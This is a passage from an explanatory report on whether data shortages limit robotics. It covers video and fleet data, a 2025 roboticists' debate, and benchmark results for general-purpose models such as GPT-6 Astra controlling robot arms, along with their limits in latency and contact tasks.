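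Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. If robots could learn from all of it as effectively as from their own recordings, the gap would fall to about a factor of three. Much of the video has nothing to do with handling objects, but some of it shows people cooking, folding laundry and stacking cups.

Video is hard to use as robot training data because it is two-dimensional. Software can track hands and objects approximately, but Goldberg thought that recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements would remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. Even perfect tracking would not show how hard the hand was gripping. O’Shei points out that video lacks touch, the forces at the joints and the limits of any particular robot's motors.

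Companies have partly avoided the problem by taking the measurements as they film new video. Human-1M records hand positions along with the images, so software can work out how a robot's arm would follow the same path. RoboScience tracks the object's movement instead of the hand's, which should make an example useful to robots with quite different grippers.

NVIDIA trained its latest robot model, GR00T 2, on robot recordings and the 100,000 public hours of Human-1M. Without any demonstration, it completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once. It succeeded 71% of the time on average with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five. Docca also reports that it can transfer skills from human demonstrations to different robot bodies without demonstrations on the robot. Goldberg was probably right about ordinary internet video, but he underestimated what companies could do with video made for training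 robots.

### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025, at a conference in Atlanta, six roboticists debated whether data would solve robotics, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments in Science Robotics, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* also describes them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that those models fail in ordinary homes and nobody can write down from first principles how to fold laundry. In Rus's laboratory, volunteers chop and pour while wearing sensors that record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness.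 With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers previously had to code by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, wanted robots to rely on explicit models of the world too. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," she said. Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland argued that the success of data in language would not carry over to robotics, because real-world robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park of Seoul National University thought that known principles of motion and force could help engineers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with models, and gave examples of robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

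Rus and Tedrake said that people often learn how to do something before they know why it works, and history supports them. Engineers built sailing ships and combustion engines long before they had a full theory of either. Results since the debate also favour them, because GEN-1 and GR00T 2 improved mainly through learning. But Kaelbling was talking about safety, and a high average success rate does not show that a robot is safe. A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 can still do something dangerous the one time it fails, and its developers may have no way to predict when.

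### Data from working robots

Goldberg's own remedy combines ideas from both sides. He accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that general learning methods end up beating carefully designed ones. He expects learning alone to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but questions how soon. Until then, he wants companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data as they work.

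This engineering consists of separate modules that people can test and replace one at a time. One module might calculate the joint angles that put a gripper in the right place, and another might plan a path that avoids obstacles. Learning can handle the parts that engineers can't specify, such as where to grasp a crumpled parcel.

Ambi's machines work this way. They have sorted more than 100 million packages. They drop one a few times an hour, and a person helps. Ambi used the recordings to improve the sorting and then to develop a machine that stacks packages, a very different skill. Goldberg sees the same cycle at Waymo, whose cars gather data on city streets that helps them learn to merge on highways.

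The recordings are realistic by definition, and customers pay for the work that produces them. They also include the robot's own mistakes, which recordings of people can't. But they cover few tasks. Most industrial robots repeat the same weld or dab of paint, so their owners save little of the data, and even Ambi's 22 years of data come mostly from handling packages. A model will probably learn less from the next 100 million packages than from the last 100 million, and it won't learn unrelated tasks, such as making a bed, from any of them.

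The speed of the cycle depends on the number of robots. At Ambi's average of five and a half years of data per calendar year, reaching Goldberg's target would take 18,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 general-purpose robots working 20 hours a day would need 12 years, and a million would need about six weeks. Getting the first 10,000 into enough different jobs is difficult because customers will buy them only if they already work well after training on much less data.

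## Can general-purpose AI models do without that data?

In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers had joined the company's main research group, while the hardware and applied robotics staff had moved to its Applied division. At the start of the year, OpenAI had expected to make progress on robots by building on models like Sora, its video generator. Its general-purpose models had since begun to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

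OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, and its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later gave the shortage of robot data as one reason. The company resumed robotics work in 2024. By early 2026, about 100 people were recording robot data in three shifts at a laboratory in San Francisco, and the company was planning a second laboratory, according to iFeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). If a frontier model can control a robot without such recordings, the shortage matters much less.

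The reorganisation is weak evidence that general-purpose models can do without that data, and the experiments are more informative. OpenAI may have reorganised to save money. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already dropped other projects, including Sora. It also still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

### How a language model moves an arm

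OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The following week, one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the fifth attempt was strikingly good. Earlier language models had mostly been used to plan what robots should do. In 2022, Google's SayCan could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the robot.

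Astra chooses the movements itself. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, describe the usual cycle:

1. Astra receives images from three cameras and the measured positions of both arms.
2. It replies with a target position and angle for one or both grippers, and how far each should open.
3. Conventional planning software works out how the joints should get there and moves the arms.
4. Astra receives new images and chooses the next target.

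Wang and colleagues tested how much depends on the software that connects Astra to the robot. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, which gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above:

| Change to the software | Score | Minimum cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (official version) | 29.7 | Not given |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | $3.76 |
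| Stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds, so that Astra can look again | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Report the robot's own grip readings | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Estimate distances from the images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let Astra calculate positions with code, with no limit on its number of decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

The model was the same in every version, so much of its apparent weakness came from the software around it. None of these versions used robot demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also describe frontier models as controlling robots without robot-specific training. But OpenAI had been recording robot data since 2025, and the claim would need qualifying if any of that data was used to train Astra.

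The cost is far too high for ordinary work. Each attempt includes at most about 20 seconds of movement, so an hour of movement would cost at least $2,200. That is more than 100 times the $20 an hour assumed earlier for a person steering the robot.

### NVIDIA's test

The most widely reported result comes from *Astranomy* (2026), a study by J. X. Yang, A. Khetan and S. Zhang on NVIDIA's research site. They used RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks test whether a robot can recognize objects, follow procedures and understand relations such as "left of". Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes three ways in which the researchers used Astra:

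- As a direct controller, Astra generated the robot's actions itself and succeeded 66.3% of the time.
- As an agent, it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which let it keep a continuous record of its work and use other tools. It succeeded 74.8% of the time.
- As a supervisor, it oversaw a specialised robot model.

The best specialised model on the same leaderboard scored 51.0%, according to *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026). Astra's agent therefore failed about half as often, in 25% of cases compared with 49%. The agent did almost as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, which would be useful in a home.

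The difference of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be luck. It would be about four times the standard error even if each of the 120 tasks had been tried only once, and there must have been more trials than that, because the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 120. However, all of the trials took place in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by SenseTime and other institutions, describes Astra's success on RoboLab as moderate and notes that the benchmark has no training demonstrations.

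Results on other benchmarks vary widely. On tasks that require remembering what happened earlier, Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92%), according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). The best trained robot model on the leaderboard scored 61%. But *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra succeeded in 27% of attempts on RoboDojo and 19% on another benchmark.

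Other general-purpose models don't necessarily share the skill. In *ManipScope* (2026), Astra completed 185 of 240 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 58.

### Less data, or none?

Some of Astra's best results did use robot data. In the SenseTime study, before being tested on each benchmark, Astra examined any training demonstrations the benchmark included and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and short programs. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this raised its success rate from 71% to 91%. The package helped much less when the test differed from the demonstrations.

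The researchers also gave Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 82%, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again. A real robot often can't improve its success rate this way, because a failed attempt can do damage that a retry won't fix, such as breaking a glass.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes building a library of skills from a few demonstrations. Astra compares several successful demonstrations and works out what each stage is meant to achieve, such as getting hold of a container. It stores this as a reusable skill, with a check for whether the skill worked, and recalculates the movements for each new scene. The method averaged 99.9% on four sets of simulated tasks without retraining any model. Astra could also complete tasks without demonstrations, but not reliably enough for the researchers to keep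 the resulting skills.

Robots may still need some data, but these systems replace thousands of demonstrations with a handful, and sometimes with none.

### Michael's argument

In August 2026, a few weeks before Astra's release, Amelia Michael argued in an essay that trends in robot training might understate how quickly robots could improve. Robot companies were using small language and vision models to interpret instructions and identify objects. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, contained a model with three billion parameters. Once a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a more capable one adds little, so new frontier models had hardly affected robotics. Michael thought this could change abruptly if frontier models passed some threshold of ability.

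A frontier model could then control the robot itself or write code to do so, as Astra now does. It could also direct a smaller vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes such a system, in which the smaller model stays fixed. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra as the director raised success on one benchmark from 72% to 93%. On a second benchmark, of household tasks, the overall success rate hardly changed, at 57% and 59%. It tripled from 14% to 42.5% on combinations of skills that were not in the training data, but fell from 61% to 44% on familiar combinations.

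General-purpose models might also help by building better simulations. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a researcher who gave Astra the images and movements from a real robot demonstration. Astra worked out the camera positions and physical properties and rebuilt the scene in a simulator, where the robot could repeat the movements. If frontier models could infer friction and other forces accurately, companies could train robots in simulation with little or no new real-world data.

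A frontier model might also infer what existing videos don't show, such as the robot movements that would produce the result shown. Docca reports that NVIDIA already offers software that turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations. NVIDIA also offers a model that reconstructs hand movements in 3D. Michael also suggested that frontier models might invent new designs for robot models or entirely new training methods.

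Scaling trends would miss such changes because each describes a single method. Generalist's formula, for example, depends only on the amount of training data, so it could not have predicted that replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra, without extra robot data, would triple the success rate on new combinations of skills.

Michael did not treat this outcome as certain. Advanced robots might need information that companies can collect only slowly, for instance by teleoperation. Coding agents had already become very useful in related fields without dramatically speeding up robotics, which might mean that real-world data was essential. Robots trained in the ordinary way might also reach human level first, making any help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

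The observation about coding agents soon became outdated. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, said that after earlier upgrades robots still couldn't do the things they couldn't do before, whereas Astra made a qualitative difference (徐, 2026, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). The evidence so far is mainly for controlling robots and directing smaller models. For simulation, video and new training methods, there are promising tools but few measurements of how much they improve robots.

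### Delay

A humanoid robot adjusts its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second to stay upright. At 500 adjustments a second, it has two milliseconds for each. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in one millisecond, so a reply from a data centre more than 200 kilometres away would arrive too late even if the model computed it instantly. Astra often pauses for several seconds, and a pause of just two seconds would make the robot miss 1,000 adjustments. Huxiu reports that when someone let Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds.

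The usual reply is to divide the work between a small, fast controller on the robot, which keeps it balanced, and the frontier model, which decides where to go and what to pick up. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra, using ready-made whole-body controllers for a simulated humanoid, beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks. Dividing the work can also save money. Astra used about 12 million tokens per attempt at RoboDojo with a smaller robot model assisting it, compared with 23 million alone.

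This answers the objection about balance but not the one about surprises. If a cup starts to tip while Astra is generating an instruction, that instruction will be based on an out-of-date image. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need another model to fall back on if its connection to Astra failed.

Robot models have become faster before. The largest version of Google's RT-2, an early vision-language-action model with 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's later model π0 produces 50 a second, but it is much smaller. Nobody has yet shown that a model as capable as Astra can react as quickly as π0.

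### Contact

In tests that Huxiu describes, Astra used a robot arm to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the puzzle piece needs precise alignment, and pushing it slightly off-centre can jam it.

The SenseTime study found the same pattern in tests of Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including single arms, dexterous hands and a humanoid. Astra did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also had trouble detecting whether an action had physically succeeded.

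A sense of touch may help. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) gave Astra touch readings and guidance drawn from expert demonstrations on five tasks, such as inserting a peg and pulling out a key. Astra succeeded 93.8% of the time. Despite the title, the best specialised model did slightly better, at 96.2%. But Astra came close without special training, so contact is not a fundamental barrier for general-purpose models. Working in an unfamiliar kitchen would still be much harder than these five tasks with expert guidance.

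### Experience of a particular site

Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for training robots on data in the 2025 debate. According to O'Shei, he has pointed out that robotics companies working in factories collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. Such data might show how one supplier's boxes crumple or which shelf is slightly crooked.

A frontier model might be able to learn these details on the job by keeping notes, as Nie and colleagues' system does, but the evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues gave Astra demonstrations or let it build its own library of operations, neither change clearly improved on their standard version, and both cost more. Tedrake's point is strongest where customers need very high reliability, because rare local problems then cause most of the remaining failures.

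Roboticists disagree about how much these objections matter. An investor quoted by Huxiu said that about a third of participants at a major robotics conference in late September thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general and specialised models to share the work, and the rest thought general models would never really solve physical problems. These figures are the investor's impressions rather than survey results. The middle view fits the evidence best for now.

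### Mathematics and housework

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult math problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. But in the SenseTime study, Astra's results on household activities were among its weakest, even when it had demonstrations to learn from. It could lose track of side effects, such as a refrigerator door it had left open.

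A single scale of "AI capability" can't represent both results. Astra would rank above almost everyone in mathematics but below many small children on the puzzle-piece task. Moravec's paradox describes much the same contrast.

The same general-purpose model brought large advances in both abilities, so they are not independent either. The divide also isn't simply between thinking and moving, since Astra scored 92% on the memory tasks, about level with the 90.5% recorded for people, who controlled the robot through a different interface. Astra does best when it can stop, look again and correct a mistake. Mathematics nearly always allows this, because a wrong line in a proof does no damage and the problem doesn't change while the model thinks. Because housework only sometimes allows it, a higher score in mathematics is a reason to expect better robots but can't show how much better they will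 be at washing the dishes.
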